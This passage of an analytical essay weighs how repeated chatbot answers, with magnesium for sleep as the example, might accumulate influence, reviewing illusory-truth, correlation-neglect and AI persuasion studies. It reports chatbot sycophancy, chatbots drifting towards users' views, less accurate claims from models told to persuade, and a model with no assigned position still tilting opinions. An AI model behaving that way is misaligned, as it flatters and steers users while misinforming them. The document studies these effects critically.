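Part of the explanation is that the increase has an upper limit. If half of the participants support the favoured candidate at the start, the increase can't exceed 100%, and the Alexa experiment nearly reached that limit. But the same pattern appears where results were well below the maximum. In the search experiment, the total increase never exceeded 22.6%. In the three-platform experiment, participants also marked their preference on a scale from −5 to 5, and the average shift towards the favoured candidate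 was 1.40 points after one platform, 1.91 after two and 2.27 after three.

The timing limits what we can infer from these results about months of use. In the three-platform study, people spent at most five minutes on the search engine, and the other two tasks were to scroll through 30 posts and to ask one question. They answered the survey immediately after each task and went straight on to the next, so the effect had no time to fade, and there was no follow-up. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge this and note that exposures spread over time might have a larger or smaller effect.

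Using voters who barely knew the candidates probably made the shifts larger as well. The participants were American and the candidates were two Australian politicians, except in the search experiment, which used Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in May 2016. Voters who knew the candidates moved much less, although the platform was also different.

In the X experiment, all six biased messages were different, and in the second round of the search experiment, 20 of the 30 results were new. The gains shrank even though participants kept getting new material, which is evidence against the idea that gains shrink only when the same message is repeated.

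People may notice sustained bias. In an earlier experiment with the Alexa simulation, which Epstein and colleagues summarize, 4.9% of participants suspected bias after one answer and 40.7% after six. Votes still shifted more after six answers (65.8%) than after one (43.8%), so suspicion didn't cancel the effect, unlike in the microcredit interview, where repetition made readers trust the speaker less.

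### Two weeks of articles about supplements

Secară and Opre (2026), in *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News*, ran the media experiment closest to the magnesium case. Over two weeks, they gave people in Romania one article of about 450 to 500 words a day on 12 days. One group read only favourable articles about dietary supplements, including one that recommended magnesium for sleep. A second group read only unfavourable articles, a third read both kinds, and a control group read about space. Before the first article, after one week and after two, participants used 100-point sliders to rate how effective and how harmful supplements are, and whether they would recommend them to a loved one. The three ratings were combined into a score from 0 to 300, with higher scores meaning a more favourable view.

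| Group | Start | After one week | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable articles (68 people) | 190 | 201 | 206 |
| Unfavourable articles (51) | 202 | 151 | 148 |
| Both kinds (52) | 200 | 185 | 176 |
| Space articles (57) | 204 | 188 | 188 |

The control group's score fell by 16 points even though it saw no articles about supplements. Relative to that group, unfavourable articles lowered the score by 36 points in the first week and by 38 over the full two weeks. Favourable articles raised it by 27 points in the first week and by 32 over the full two weeks, but the group that saw them started lower than the others, and its final score wasn't significantly different from the control group's. In both cases, most of the change came in the first week.

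The result for the group that read both kinds of article is hard to interpret. Because of a technical error, this group always read a negative article the day before each test, and its decline may reflect that order.

Secară and Opre attribute the changes to familiarity. They argue that better arguments are unlikely to explain the changes because the groups trusted their articles equally. Equal trust doesn't rule this out, because a reader can trust two articles equally and still learn from one of them that a supplement interacts with a medicine. The articles covered different topics, from sleep to diabetes, and no group read the same article every day, so the experiment can't separate familiarity from new information. A third of the 345 people who enrolled dropped out, partly because the platform removed anyone who missed a day.

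The effect barely grew in the second week, probably because the second six unfavourable articles did less than the first six. If they had worked equally well, and a share r of the first week's effect had survived, the total would have been 36 × (1 + r) points. For the total to be 38, r would have to be about 0.06, meaning that 94% of the first week's effect vanished in a week. The truth effect fades much more slowly. With around 50 people in each group, though, the averages could easily be off by several points.

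If 40% survived instead, as in the trivia study, about 14 of the first week's 36 points would have been left by the end. The second week's articles would have contributed about 24 points, most of which only replaced what had faded. Repetition can therefore continue to have a good deal of influence even when ratings stay flat. After the first few weeks, more answers about magnesium might not make the claim seem any truer, but they could keep the belief from fading. An experiment could test this by stopping the answers for half of the participants and checking whether their ratings fall.

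## What changes when every repetition comes from the same AI system?

The estimates for the magnesium question assume that someone asks it every three days and gets the same answer each time. Surveys and chat logs provide a partial check on this assumption. They show how often people use chatbots and what they ask about, but they don't measure how many times one person sees the same claim.

### How often do people come back to a question?

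In February 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots and 24% used them every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In the same survey, 20% said they used chatbots for medical advice and 13% for news. Four months later, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, asked about eight specific health reasons for using chatbots, such as understanding lab results, and 34% of adults gave at least one. Some of the increase from 20% may be real growth, but people also report uses from a list that they would otherwise forget to mention.

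Few people regularly ask chatbots about health. EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* cites an October 2025 survey in which 7% of US adults used chatbots often or extremely often for health information, while 59% never did. OpenAI's figures also suggest that most people ask only occasionally. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that one in four of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users, or 200 million people, asks about healthcare in a given week, and more than 40 million people ask on a given day. Over seven days, that is about 280 million person-days, so the average asker does so on about 1.4 days a week. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) notes that some of those questions concern medical bills and insurance.

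*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on individuals. It uses the ChatGPT histories of 300 people in the US and Europe, who were paid to donate them. Everyone had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so these were heavier users than most. On average, they had 461 conversations over 714 days. Health was the most common topic, accounting for 10.1% of conversations, or about 47 per person, one every 15 days. These conversations ranged from skin care to medication doses.

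Twenty conversations about magnesium in two months would therefore be extreme, about five times the average number these heavy users had about all health topics combined. Individuals vary widely, and someone with chronic insomnia may well ask far more often than most, but a handful of answers to one question over several months seems more typical. A handful can still have much of the effect of twenty, because the first few repetitions add the most. If each doubling adds 0.25 points, as in the text-message study, and none of the effect fades, four earlier answers would raise a rating by 0.6 points and twenty by 1.1.

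People do repeat their questions, though. For *MeanCache*, Gill, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran a script on the computers of 20 regular ChatGPT users to compare each person's queries by meaning. The users had sent about 27,000 queries in total, over an average of 332 days. On average, 31% of a person's queries closely resembled an earlier one.

The 31% presumably includes people who reworded a question seconds after a poor answer, or who asked for the same kind of edit to different emails, so it doesn't show that 31% of the claims people read were repeats. Earlier research that Gill and colleagues cite found that people also resubmit about a third of their search engine queries, so the habit is not new. But a search engine returns several pages by different authors, whereas a chatbot gives one answer.

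Repetition may become more common as people get used to chatbots. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day than they did at first. They have also tried twice as many kinds of task, although that count can only go up. If most of the extra messages go to new tasks, people may not see any particular claim much more often.

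In many conversations, a factual claim has little chance to recur. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, information seeking and writing make up nearly 80% of conversations, and a chatbot polishing a cover letter makes very few factual claims. But information seeking rose from 14% to 24% of conversations in a year, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*.

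News is a smaller part of chatbot use than health. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that in August 2025, 2% of US adults often got news from chatbots and 7% sometimes did. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that across many countries, weekly use for news had risen from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% of people called AI their main source. None of these surveys gives a separate figure for political questions. People also see AI claims without opening a chatbot. In a Pew Research Center survey, 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries above search results.

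### Do the answers agree?

Asking again leads to repetition only if the answer stays the same. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), a paper on the design of AI search systems, notes that similar questions from different users can produce identical or nearly identical answers. Its example is two ways of asking about the history of Hawaii, a much easier test than a question on which experts disagree. The paper mentions this overlap as a way to save computation and does not measure how closely the answers agree.

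One way to make those savings is a semantic cache, which stores old answers and reuses one when a new question means nearly the same thing. Gill and colleagues built a version that keeps each person's questions and answers on their own device. If a chatbot used such a cache, someone who asked about magnesium every few days might get exactly the same text each time.

A chatbot's wording is partly random unless it reuses a cached answer, and its conclusion may depend on the model version, the web pages it finds and what it has stored about the user. The answer also depends on the question, so "Does magnesium help with sleep?" tends to get a different answer from "Why can't I sleep even though I take magnesium?"

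Even a little inconsistency could matter a lot. Suppose 16 of the twenty answers conclude that magnesium helps and four conclude that it doesn't. On the same logarithmic curve:

- The 16 answers raise the rating of "magnesium helps" by 0.25 × log₂(17) ≈ 1.0 points.
- The four answers raise the rating of "magnesium doesn't help" by 0.25 × log₂(5) ≈ 0.6 points.
- The first claim gains only about 0.4 points on the second, compared with 1.1 if all twenty answers had agreed.

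So a fifth of the answers would cancel more than half of the advantage. Halving the number of answers while keeping them consistent would reduce it much less, because ten agreeing answers would still give about 0.9 points. The calculation treats the two claims separately, though, and a reader who notices the contradiction might trust the chatbot less on both. Still, it suggests that cumulative influence may depend more on how consistent a chatbot's answers are than on how often people ask.

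### The same meaning in different words

Most illusory-truth experiments repeat a statement word for word, while a chatbot usually repeats the meaning in different words, which psychologists call gist repetition. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of g = 0.63 for gist repetition and 0.36 for verbatim repetition. But only 16 of the 366 estimates involved gist repetition, the interval for the gist average runs from 0.35 to 0.91, and the difference between the two averages was not significant (p = 0.24). The studies also differed in other ways that these averages don't adjust for. The results are fairly good evidence that rewording doesn't remove the effect, but they give no reason to think that rewording strengthens it.

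Both leading explanations can account for this. If fluency drives the effect, repetition presumably makes the idea easier to grasp, even when the wording changes. According to referential theory, a paraphrase strengthens the same links in memory as the original sentence.

However, this effect depends on the meaning staying consistent from one encounter to the next, according to Udry and Barber, whose argument Ye and colleagues summarize. Two sentences can mention the same things and still not support each other. For example, "Magnesium helps people fall asleep" should seem no truer after an earlier answer that "Shops sell magnesium to help people fall asleep, but it rarely works".

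Real answers will often fall in between. On Monday the chatbot might write that magnesium probably helps a little, and on Thursday that it helps older people who don't get enough of it. A reader may treat these as the same claim or as two different ones. The 16 estimates can't show how much the meaning can change before the effect disappears.

### One voice taken for many

Repetition by one person can also change what people think others believe. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) showed this in six experiments in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*. In the first, 177 students read comments from an invented focus group of five New Jersey homeowners on whether the state should preserve open space. The students then estimated how strongly the group supported the idea, on a scale from 1 to 7, and what share of all New Jersey homeowners supported it.

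| What students read | Focus group's support | Share of homeowners in favour |
|---|---|---|
| One comment from Jim | 4.66 | 57% |
| Three comments from Jim | 5.43 | 66% |
| One comment each from Jim, Mark and John | 6.22 | 72% |

Two more comments from Jim raised the estimate of the group's support by 0.77 points, about half as much as comments from two more people did (1.56 points). Weaver and colleagues write that one person's repeated opinion was on average 90% as influential as three people's, but they seem to have compared the raw ratings. By that measure, even a single comment from Jim was 75% as influential as comments from three people, so the gain over one comment is a better measure of the effect of repetition.

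Jim gave a slightly different reason each time, so the students also had more arguments to consider. Another experiment avoided this problem by using exact copies. In it, 305 students read an email from a member of an invented Belgian political party who wanted the party to take a more moderate position on reproductive rights. For some, two copies appeared below the email, as if by a software error. These students estimated that 44% of party members agreed with the writer, compared with 38% among those who saw the email once. The result held among the 271 students who correctly reported that there was one writer and whether the statements were identical. Evidently, people can know they are reading the same opinion from the same person and still overestimate how many others share it.

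Knowing something about the group offers some protection. When Harvard students read one person's repeated comments about the invented party, their estimate of support rose from 43% to 63%. When the same comments came from a Republican, the estimate didn't rise, presumably because the students already knew where the Republican Party stood. But this protection may not last. A Princeton experiment asked students whether the university should open professional schools. Repetition by one student had no effect when participants gave their estimates immediately, but it raised estimated support from 3.55 to 4.37 on the seven-point scale when they spent about five minutes reading an unrelated article before estimating. Weaver and colleagues think the opinion still felt familiar after the delay but participants were less aware of why, much as the source dissociation account would predict.

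All six experiments measured how popular people thought an opinion was, not whether they agreed with it. Weaver and colleagues describe a 1981 study by Harkins and Petty in which one student who gave three arguments for a compulsory exam persuaded people no more than one who gave a single argument. Repetition may still affect belief indirectly, because people often treat a widely held opinion as more likely to be true.

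It is also unclear how far the finding applies to chatbots. Jim was a homeowner, so his view was some evidence of what homeowners think. A chatbot is neither a doctor nor a person with insomnia, so its answer isn't evidence of either group's views in the same way. But people may read the answer as a summary of what doctors or researchers think. If so, seeing it for the twentieth time could make experts seem to agree more strongly than seeing it once did, even though the chatbot had gathered no new opinions in between.

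### Counting one answer several times

Economists study a related error called correlation neglect, in which people treat reports that share one origin as if they were independent evidence. A small calculation shows how much damage it can do. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that magnesium helps or doesn't, and asks a source that is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct. The source's answer is that it helps. By Bayes' rule, the person should update like this:

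new odds = old odds × (0.7 / 0.3)

The old odds are 1 to 1, so the new odds are 7 to 3, which is a probability of 70%. If the source simply repeats itself, the person has learned nothing new and should stay at 70%. But if they treat each answer as coming from a separate source with the same accuracy, they multiply by 0.7 / 0.3 every time:

| Answers that magnesium helps | Justified confidence | Confidence if each counts as independent |
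|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 84.5% |
| 3 | 70% | 92.7% |
| 5 | 70% | 98.6% |
| 20 | 70% | over 99.99% |

After five answers, the person thinks there is a 1.4% chance of being wrong, when the real chance is 30%.

The middle column is slightly too strict for a real chatbot. A later answer adds evidence if it draws on a new trial or comes from a better model. A steady answer can also be informative if the chatbot is more likely to change its answer when it is wrong. Suppose it gives the same answer five times in a row 90% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. Five matching answers then justify a confidence of (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 81%, which is more than 70% but still far below 98.6%.

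Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people make this mistake by asking participants to estimate an unknown number from several computers' reports. In the difficult version, participants saw one computer's estimate directly, along with three reports that each averaged this estimate with a different computer's. If the first estimate is 100 and the other three computers' estimates are all 20, each averaged report is 60. Someone who takes all four reports at face value averages 100, 60, 60 and 60 and gets 70. Someone who works out the original estimates averages 100, 20, 20 and 20 and gets 40. Many participants took the reports at face value, though others didn't, and directing participants' attention to the original estimates helped a good deal.

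That experiment made the shared origin hard to see, but someone who asks the same chatbot again knows where the answer comes from. They probably wouldn't deliberately count twenty answers as twenty independent opinions. The trivia experiments suggest that they don't do so unconsciously either, since Hassan and Barber's participants were still far from certain of statements they had seen 27 times. The comparison is loose because no source vouched for those statements, but the last column of the table is best read as an upper limit.

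Correlation neglect is more plausible when a claim reaches someone by several routes. For example, a friend, a social media post and a chatbot might all recommend magnesium, when the friend and the writer of the post had both asked that same chatbot. *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) presents a mathematical model of people who talk to each other repeatedly and don't adjust for having heard the same information before. In the model, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate their information is. ChatGPT, which 44% of US adults use, would have a very large influence in a model like this even if it were no more accurate than anyone else.

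### When several chatbots agree

A careful user might ask a second chatbot, and many people already use more than one. In the Pew Research Center survey, 49% of US adults use a chatbot, and the shares who use each of the seven chatbots covered add up to 116%, so the average user uses more than two.

A second opinion is more useful when it is more independent of the first. Chatbots from different companies learn from much of the same public text and may find the same web pages, so they can make the same mistake. Suppose again that each chatbot is right 70% of the time. There is a 50% chance that both answers come from the same source, in which case they always match. Otherwise, they are independent.

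- If magnesium helps, both chatbots give that answer with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.595.
- If it doesn't, both wrongly answer that it helps with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.195.
- From even odds, their agreement justifies a confidence of 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195) ≈ 75%.

Agreement between two independent chatbots would justify 84.5% confidence, so the possibility of a shared origin removes about two thirds of the value of the second opinion. If five chatbots all agree, again with a 50% chance that their answers share one origin, the justified confidence is about 74%, slightly lower than for two. Five independent sources that are each right 70% of the time would usually not all agree, so complete agreement suggests that they aren't independent.

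The 50% figure is invented. The true overlap will differ from topic to topic, and users can't easily estimate it. Two chatbots that both recommend magnesium in their own words look like separate advisers, whereas the same chatbot asked twice doesn't. People who compare several chatbots may therefore be more prone to correlation neglect than people who stick to one.

### What users bring to the conversation

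Unlike participants in the trivia experiments, chatbot users choose what to ask, so a chatbot can't do much to promote magnesium to people who never mention their sleep. But this limit may be weakening. Karnam and colleagues looked at conversations with more than one exchange and found that the share in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period they studied. They included cases where users only supplied information that ChatGPT had asked for. The chatbot therefore often has some influence on where conversations go next, though it doesn't necessarily choose the subject in half of them.

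Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions and 33% ask about the reliability of a news source, according to the Reuters Institute. These checks are weaker if the same chatbot supplied the claim, because both answers may rest on the same mistake. Checking the original source is better. Across 27 countries, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and somewhat under half of those users (4% of all respondents) said they always or often clicked through to the original reports. Chatbot users were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify information. These figures are self-reported and may overstate how often people check.

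People show less sign of doubting what chatbots tell them about health. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of people who use chatbots for health considered the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5% considered it not too or not at all helpful.

Most people also hear from other sources. Pew Research Center reported in April 2026 that 66% of Americans got health information at least sometimes from people with similar health problems, compared with 22% who got it from chatbots. Of those who got it from chatbots, 61% also got it from social media. If these sources disagree with the chatbot, a few encounters could offset a good part of its influence, as four dissenting answers out of twenty did in the calculation above. If they agree with it, they add repetitions that the person's chat logs would not record.

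The chatbot may also take its view from the user. AI researchers use "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are correct. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, assigned 266 people to discuss a controversial topic with a chatbot or read a fixed statement about it. The participants' opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's stance moved substantially towards theirs. When the chatbot had personal information about the participant, both moved more.

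Some of that movement could be reasonable, since a participant may have made a good point. It also happened within single conversations, and the experiment didn't test whether the chatbot would have started the next conversation closer to the person's view. A chatbot that remembers its users might do so, and someone who once mentioned that magnesium had worked for them could then get a more favourable answer every time they asked about it.

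In that case, repetition would strengthen a belief the person already had instead of introducing a new one. This limits what the chatbot can talk people into, but it makes double counting worse. Suppose someone is 70% confident that magnesium helps, and the chatbot agrees only because they said so. The agreement isn't evidence, so they should stay at 70%. If they treat it as an independent opinion that is right 70% of the time, they will move to 84.5% because they have counted their own view twice.

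Sycophancy would also make cumulative influence harder to detect. Two people might rate "magnesium helps with sleep" at 4.5 and 2.5 on the six-point scale. A sycophantic chatbot then tells the first person twenty times that it helps and the second person twenty times that it doesn't. If each rating moves by 1.1 points, the ratings become 5.6 and 1.4. The gap more than doubles, from 2.0 to 4.2 points, but the average is still 3.5. A study that reported only the average would find no effect, so researchers would need to record what each person believed beforehand and which claims the chatbot then repeated to them.

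## What have studies of repeated AI conversations found?

Most AI persuasion experiments measure a change in belief once, within minutes of the conversation. Some measure the same people's beliefs again weeks later, which shows how long the effect of one conversation lasts. A few include several conversations with each person. For the magnesium question, it matters whether the later conversations restate a claim, give new arguments for it or build trust.

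### One conversation, measured again weeks later

In their 2025 study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of the persuasive effect remained one month after two sets of conversations with GPT-4o. In one set, which covered ten issues chosen partly because initial support for them was moderate, 36% remained. In the other, which covered a much broader range of issues, 42% remained. So retention doesn't seem to depend much on which political issues the researchers pick.

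Research on voters produced a similar figure. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested chatbots before elections in the US, Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes the US experiment, in which over 2,300 people rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale in late summer 2024. They then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. Harris voters who got the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points towards Trump, and Trump voters who got the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. Chatbots that argued for the candidate people already supported had little effect on these ratings.

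In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai say that about one third of the effect remained after a month. The campaign was still running, so that third presumably lasted despite a good deal of competing news and advertising. Under the simple accumulation formula, the total effect of monthly conversations would be at most 1.5 times the effect of a single conversation.

Some participants didn't return for the second survey, but Lin and colleagues still found a reliable lasting effect when they assumed it had vanished completely in all of them. They also report figures much higher than a third. For each percentage point that people's stated probability of voting for Harris changed during the conversation, about 0.54 points remained a month later, and for Trump about 0.67. But these figures include each person's change whatever its cause, so a careless first answer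 can inflate them. Someone whose true probability is 50% but who first answers 40% will seem to have made a lasting ten-point move if they answer 50% both times afterwards. Lin and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers in their main analysis for this reason. The one-third figure is a better guide to how much of the chatbot's own effect lasts.

Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so a warning doesn't prevent a lasting effect. However, a referee in the published review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, objected that people who agree to talk to a chatbot for several minutes may be unusually open to new arguments. This would matter even more for repeated conversations, because people who dislike the first one can drop out.

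### Did moral judgments keep changing for two weeks?

The experiment by Teng and colleagues seems to contradict this pattern of gradual decay. They report that a chatbot changed people's moral judgments and that the effect grew stronger over the next two weeks.

Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For four other acts, a different chatbot kept the conversation away from morality. Participants rated the acts again straight afterwards, and 47 of them rated them once more about two weeks later.

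These are the averages for those 47 people, using the situations where the chatbot argued for leniency:

| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control conversation | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Drop beyond the control | | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Relative to the control condition, ratings fell by 0.47 points both straight after the conversation and two weeks later. The drop before subtracting the control grew from 0.50 points to 0.67, but ratings in the control condition fell too. The 26 people who also had situations where the chatbot argued for strictness did show some growth relative to the control, from 1.25 points to 1.52. The later rating did not differ significantly from the one straight after the conversation in either case. The data are therefore consistent with an effect that lasted two weeks, but they give little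 reason to think it grew.

Even the persistence should be interpreted with some caution. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, which is also where extreme ratings tend to drift when people answer again. The control situations can't fully measure this drift, because they mixed high and low ratings, which would drift in opposite directions and largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. Participants rated the same situations three times, so some may also have remembered and repeated their second answer.

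The chatbot discussed each situation with each person only once, so the "lasting changes in human moral values" in the study's title are evidence of how long the effects of one conversation last, not of what repeated conversations do. The changes also didn't extend reliably to the closely related question of how severely to punish the wrongdoer. Participants' views on punishment moved slightly straight after the conversation, but on the overall measure this effect had disappeared two weeks later.

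A University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), followed people for longer. Participants talked to a GPT-3.5 chatbot about legal markets for kidneys or free trade, and the chatbot used utilitarian, duty-based, emotional or narrative arguments. All four kinds changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes lasted at least a week. At seven weeks, only the narrative arguments still had a detectable effect when tested separately, but the pooled effect was detectable even at eighteen weeks. An effect can evidently last longer than the month that most follow-ups cover, so someone who asks a chatbot for advice every few weeks might still be somewhat influenced by several earlier answers.

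### Conversations deliver more than a short message

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations with a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation, a difference of 2.94 points on the 100-point scale. GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive, a difference of 3.60 points.

One reason could be that people can raise objections in a conversation and get a reply. But the conversations in this study also contained more text. They averaged seven turns, enough for the model to state its conclusion several times and give many more facts than a short message could. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of interaction, extra information and some repetition.

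In a later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people tried to change others' views on UK policies. The AI models beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The researchers then limited an AI's replies to about 51 words, compared with an average of 294 without the limits, and made it respond no faster than a debater would.

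Conversations lasted six to seven turns with or without the limits. The limited AI wrote about 330 words per conversation, and the unlimited AI wrote about 1,900. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the limited AI shifted opinions by roughly 9.7 points and the unlimited AI by roughly 13.9. The unlimited AI thus wrote nearly six times as much text and had an effect a little over 40% larger. Some of that gain may have come from faster replies, so the extra text may have added even less.

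These diminishing returns appeared within a single sitting, before the effect had time to fade. As in Epstein's studies, they appeared even though much of the material was probably new to people. Restating the same answer twenty times would presumably produce diminishing returns at least as strong.

Much of the extra text's effect seems to come from facts. In the 2025 study, an instruction to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.34 points to 10.60. In the Canadian election experiment by Lin and colleagues, a chatbot that argued for Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points. When the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, the increase was 2.5 points. The same instruction made no reliable difference when the chatbot argued for his opponent, Mark Carney, so facts aren't always necessary.

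If the tenth answer about magnesium brings no new facts, it may therefore lack much of what made the first persuasive, though it could still remind the reader of facts they had forgotten. The Waterloo thesis gives a reason to doubt that people need to remember the facts. Participants who remembered the AI conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, but how accurately they remembered the argument made no difference. This is a correlation, and people may remember a conversation more vividly because it changed their mind.

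The facts also don't have to be true. In the 2025 study, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was instructed to emphasize information, compared with 78% otherwise. A system that repeats its earlier answers will also repeat any mistakes in them.

### Opinions that moved without an instruction to persuade

The chatbots so far were all instructed to change people's minds, unlike the one that recommends magnesium. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. In the study, 616 people in the UK rated feminism on a scale from 0 (not gone far enough) to 10 (gone too far). Some then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. Depending on the group, its instructions gave it no position, or told it to maintain that feminism had gone too far or not far enough. None told it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views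 and got no reply.

| GPT-4o's instructions | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Maintain that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" |
| Maintain that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points towards "too far" |
| No position | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" |

Even when the model had no position to defend, it moved opinions by 0.37 points on the 11-point scale, or nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. That is a little under half of the other study's 8.34 points, although the two studies differ too much for a precise comparison. This result supports the first premise of the cumulative argument, that one ordinary conversation can change a belief a little.

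Opinions moved in one direction on average, and they moved further among people who had disagreed with the model's apparent position. Sycophancy alone would hardly have moved the average opinion. Frantzi and colleagues classified 98% of the conversations without an assigned position as sycophantic, counting softened or evaded disagreement as well as agreement, but sycophancy was not associated with how far opinions moved. The model could apparently sound agreeable while its arguments favored one side.

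This kind of lean could plausibly influence people cumulatively, because it could recur every time someone raises the subject. But the experiment can't show that the effects add up, because each person had only one conversation and answered straight afterwards. It also tested only GPT-4o, on the single topic of feminism. The control group spent less time on the topic, and participants may have felt pressure to give a progressive answer after discussing feminism for ten minutes. An experiment on a less political topic, such as magnesium, would avoid most of that pressure.

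The study also shows why researchers shouldn't measure an AI's influence mainly by asking people about it. Participants found the model about equally persuasive in all three groups, although the shifts in their opinions differed a lot. They also found sycophantic conversations more persuasive, even though the measured effect of these was no larger.

### Four conversations in four weeks

Talk2AI comes closer to repeated consultation because each participant had four weekly conversations on the same topic with the same model. Carrillo and colleagues collected the data in spring 2025. Of the 2,644 Italian adults who registered, 814 completed all four sessions and 770 remained after quality checks, giving 3,080 conversations. Each participant discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek-chat V3 or a Mistral model.

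Participants began each conversation by writing at least 50 words about the topic. The website offered ready-made ways to challenge the model, such as asking whether it was sure. Hidden instructions told the model to identify fallacies in the participant's arguments, keep its replies to about 100 words and never let the participant change the subject. After ten turns, participants answered these questions on scales that went up to 100:

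- How convinced are you of your initial arguments?
- How much has this conversation changed your opinion on the topic?
- How much did it feel like talking with a human?
- If you had €100 to divide between yourself and a relevant charity, how much would you keep?

They also wrote at least 50 words about what they now thought.

The models in Talk2AI were not assigned a position to defend or a claim to repeat, and any repetition was incidental. Because they responded to whatever the participant argued, each session probably brought some new arguments. Participants could also come to trust a model over the four weeks, so the study combines new arguments with a possible relationship.

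Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, and their main finding was what they call "inertia". Answers typically changed by about 10 points from one week to the next. People who started out highly convinced of their arguments rarely became much less so, and people at one end of a scale rarely jumped to the other. Participants reported that the conversations had changed their opinions somewhat, but their conviction stayed fairly stable.

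This is some evidence against a dramatic cumulative effect. If four conversations had led most people to abandon a firmly held view, their conviction would probably have dropped noticeably. But slower changes could easily have gone undetected.

The test for inertia is fairly easy to pass. Carrillo and colleagues sorted answers into five bands and counted how often people stayed in the same band. They then compared this with data in which they kept each person's first answer and shuffled the later ones. People stayed in the same band more often than in the shuffled data, but almost any stable opinion would produce that result, and so would a habit of putting the slider in the same place. If everyone's conviction fell by 5 points a week, which is half the typical fluctuation, many people would still stay in the same band from one week to the next, even though conviction would have fallen by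 15 points by the fourth session.

A bigger problem is that Talk2AI participants rated their conviction only after each conversation, so their conviction before the first one is unknown. In the trivia experiments and in Epstein's three-exposure studies, the first exposure had the largest effect. If the same is true here, Talk2AI's first measurement came after the largest change.

The wording of the question may also make changes of mind hard to detect. Participants wrote a new opening statement every week, so in week three they could take "your initial arguments" to mean the ones they had just written. Someone who had changed their mind since week one could then report being just as convinced of their new position. Researchers could look for such changes in the weekly statements, since the conversations are publicly available.

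Because every participant talked to a model every week, the study also can't show what four weeks of writing about climate change would have done without AI. Repeatedly writing down one's arguments might strengthen them, which could cancel out some of the AI's influence. Or people may have become bored and moved the sliders less. Only about 29% of those who registered are in the final data, and those who left may have reacted differently from those who stayed.

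### Who reports being influenced

The title of the analysis says that AI can persuade only "psychologically susceptible" people. That conclusion is based on correlations between people's characteristics and how much they said a conversation had changed their opinion. People who trusted language models more tended to report more change. Personality and enjoyment of effortful thinking also helped predict how much change people reported.

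But people who trust AI may just be more willing to say that it influenced them. This is a serious possibility because Frantzi and colleagues found that how persuasive people found a conversation was a poor guide to its measured effect. Carrillo and colleagues themselves treat the answers as a sense of having been influenced, not as a direct measure of lasting change. The word "only" in their title is therefore too strong. To support it, an experiment would need to show that people with low trust had not changed their views, by comparing their ratings before and after and including a group who didn't talk to an AI.

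The evidence for stable differences between people is more convincing. Measured characteristics of the participants and their conversations explained about 17% of the variation in reported opinion change. When Carrillo and colleagues also gave each person their own average, the statistical model explained 55%. So some people consistently reported more change than others, for reasons the questionnaires mostly didn't capture. This resembles the stable individual differences in the illusory truth effect, but it could also reflect differences in how people use the rating slider.

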